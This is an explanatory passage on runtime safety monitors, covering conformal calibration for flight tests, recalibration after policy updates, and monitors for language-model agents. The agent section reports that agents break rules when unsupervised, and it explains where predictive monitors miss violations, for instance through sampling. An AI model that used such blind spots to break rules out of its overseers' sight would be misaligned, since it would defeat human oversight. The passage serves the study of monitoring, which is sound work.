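Some robot monitors detect failures instead of predicting them. The surgical-robot study counts a failure as detected if the score exceeds the threshold when the failure begins or later. Detection at that point can be early enough to retry a failed grasp, but too late if the failure is itself the violation.

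To limit missed violations, engineers have to calibrate the monitor on unsafe runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact handling is still uncertain. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity, and the monitor has to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before this happens.

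Feldman and colleagues simulated aircraft with randomly varied handling until they had 50 unsafe flights. Their monitor uses three recent readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It warns the pilot if the predicted state is close enough to the nearest unsafe example, relative to its distance from the nearest safe one. They used conformal prediction to set this threshold so that at most a chosen share of unsafe flights would pass without a timely warning. They repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 flights. The share of missed violations stayed below the chosen limit.

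With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 unsafe flights. If only one flight in 10,000 is unsafe, engineers would have to simulate about ten million flights to collect that many.

This calibration does not limit false alarms, since a monitor that warned the pilot constantly would never miss a violation. In the tests, the nearest-example method separated safe flights from unsafe ones well, but comparing the predicted acceleration with the known limit worked better. The warning time is also very short, given that a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal.

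### When updates change the policy

Both kinds of calibration assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) specifies that both sets of runs must be independent samples from the same distribution. A learning agent breaks this condition whenever an update changes how it behaves. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore treats a calibrated threshold as valid only for the policy that produced the data.

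An update may be harmless but still cause many more false alarms. For example, if a car learns to follow other vehicles at 20 metres instead of 30, its risk scores may rise in every run even though both distances are safe. An update may also create a new kind of failure, such as drifting out of the lane, and the monitor may give it a low score if no calibration run contained such a failure.

Recalibrating after each update takes new labelled runs, which are harder to get when the monitor is effective. When an alarm triggers a switch to a fallback, nobody finds out whether the violation would have happened. To get these labels, engineers would have to ignore some alarms, which is only acceptable in a simulator.

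Several methods correct the limit without starting again if the change is small. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the permitted error rises from $\alpha$ to at most $\alpha + \rho$, where $\rho$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new situations. With a 5% limit and a change of 3%, errors can reach 8%. Engineers could restore the 5% limit by calibrating at 2%, which moves the threshold from the 95th to the 98th smallest of 99 scores. If the change is 5% or more, no calibration can restore the 5% limit.

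*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* instead assumes a known limit on how much a policy update can raise any run's score. If the old threshold is 4.0 and an update can raise a score by at most 0.5, a threshold of 4.5 remains valid. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also compares scores before and after an update, for several interacting systems. But if the score is an alarm score calibrated on successful runs, raising the threshold to preserve the limit on false alarms also makes the monitor less sensitive to real danger.

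The correction has the opposite effect if engineers calibrate the monitor's prediction errors. Suppose the monitor predicts that a car will be 3 metres from an obstacle in one second, and 95% of such predictions are wrong by at most 2 metres. The car should stay at least 1 metre away, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the engineers widen the margin to 3.5 metres because road conditions may have changed, the range of likely distances includes a collision and the alarm sounds. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) widens the range to cover any change up to a stated size, and acknowledges that one version of the method can be too cautious. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses such a range to trigger a safety override when the worst trajectory within it would break a rule.

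All these corrections need somebody to limit the size of the change beforehand, but adaptive conformal prediction does not. It widens the range after each wrong prediction and narrows it slightly after each correct one, so that the error rate approaches its target over time. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares the two approaches and finds that the adaptive one can handle any change but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Its weakness for invariants is that it corrects itself only after making errors, and its long-run average allows many errors just after a change.

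### Monitors for language-model agents

Language models that act as agents, for instance by using software tools, pose the same problem, but a monitor cannot use physics to predict what they will do. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models their behaviour as a Markov chain in which a violation is a state that the agent cannot leave. It uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from each state to the others, then calculates in advance how likely each state is to lead to a violation, so the monitor only has to look up the result for the current state.

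The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. If those rates held where one run in 100 led to a violation, about one alarm in 13 would be correct. In the experiments, every agent eventually committed a violation when unsupervised, so an alarm that was always on would be correct over a long enough run. A useful warning therefore has to indicate how soon the violation is likely.

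The agent itself can also serve as the predictor. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) expresses rules in linear temporal logic and uses a language model only to label what happened at each step. A conventional program then checks the sequence of labels. This helps because language models are poor at tracking rules over time. In the paper's tests, smaller models began to make mistakes on a simple rule when about ten steps separated the two relevant events.

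To predict violations, the monitor samples several ways in which the agent might continue over the next three steps and counts how many break a rule. If the share is too high, it can respond in one of three ways:

- generate five alternative outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations,
- remind the agent of the rule it is about to break, or
- take the next output from a copy of the model whose only instructions are to follow the rules.

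Alamdari and colleagues tested these responses in a delivery-planning task, a cooking game and simulated science experiments, with 40 runs for each setting. For every combination of model and task, at least one response reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. But some violations remained, and no response was best in every setting.

Sampling can miss an unlikely violation. If the agent has a 5% chance of breaking a rule in the next three steps, ten samples contain no violation about 60% of the time. The samples also continue the agent's outputs without new responses from the environment, so they may miss a violation that depends on one.

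A fall in violations does not prove that the predictions caused it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in two environments and found that safety gains could persist even with corrupted predictions. Perhaps any warning, even a wrong one, makes an agent more careful. Agents also sometimes committed violations after receiving correct predictions. Giving predictions a larger role did not consistently improve safety and sometimes reduced the number of completed tasks. The predictions were also much less reliable further ahead, where an early warning would be most useful.

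*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can foresee violations in 1,000 sequences of actions from areas such as law and cybersecurity. The model sees only the harmless-looking steps before any openly unethical act and judges how likely the sequence is to end in one. Such a test cannot measure whether an agent would act on the warning.

### When a learned alarm can support an invariant

A learned alarm used as the only protection can lower the violation rate but cannot enforce an invariant, because any violation it misses can still happen. It may be the best available option for many language-model agents, because nobody has a model from which to compute a recoverable set. Some rules for these agents need no prediction. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. The payment software can enforce this rule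 exactly by refusing the transaction, whatever the agent does.

A learned monitor can safely provide early warnings if a shield with a sound model enforces the invariant independently. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second had to start braking 12 metres from a stationary obstacle. A learned monitor might recognise a queue of traffic from further away and slow the car gently. If it misses the queue, the shield still brakes at 12 metres, and if it raises a false alarm, the car loses a few seconds. Neither error breaks the invariant, as long as the shield also checks any action the monitor triggers.

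This changes if the learned monitor can relax the shield. If the monitor misclassifies a wet road as dry and the shield waits to brake until the car is 12 metres from the obstacle instead of 22, the car hits it at about 7 metres per second. The shield's guarantee then holds only if the monitor never makes that error.

A learned monitor can also detect signs that one of the shield's assumptions has failed, such as brakes that have become too weak. If the monitor gives no warning, the shield's guarantee is lost only if the brakes are in fact too weak. If the brakes become too weak in one car in 1,000 each year and the monitor misses 5% of these cases, about one car in 20,000 each year continues to drive with a guarantee that no longer holds.
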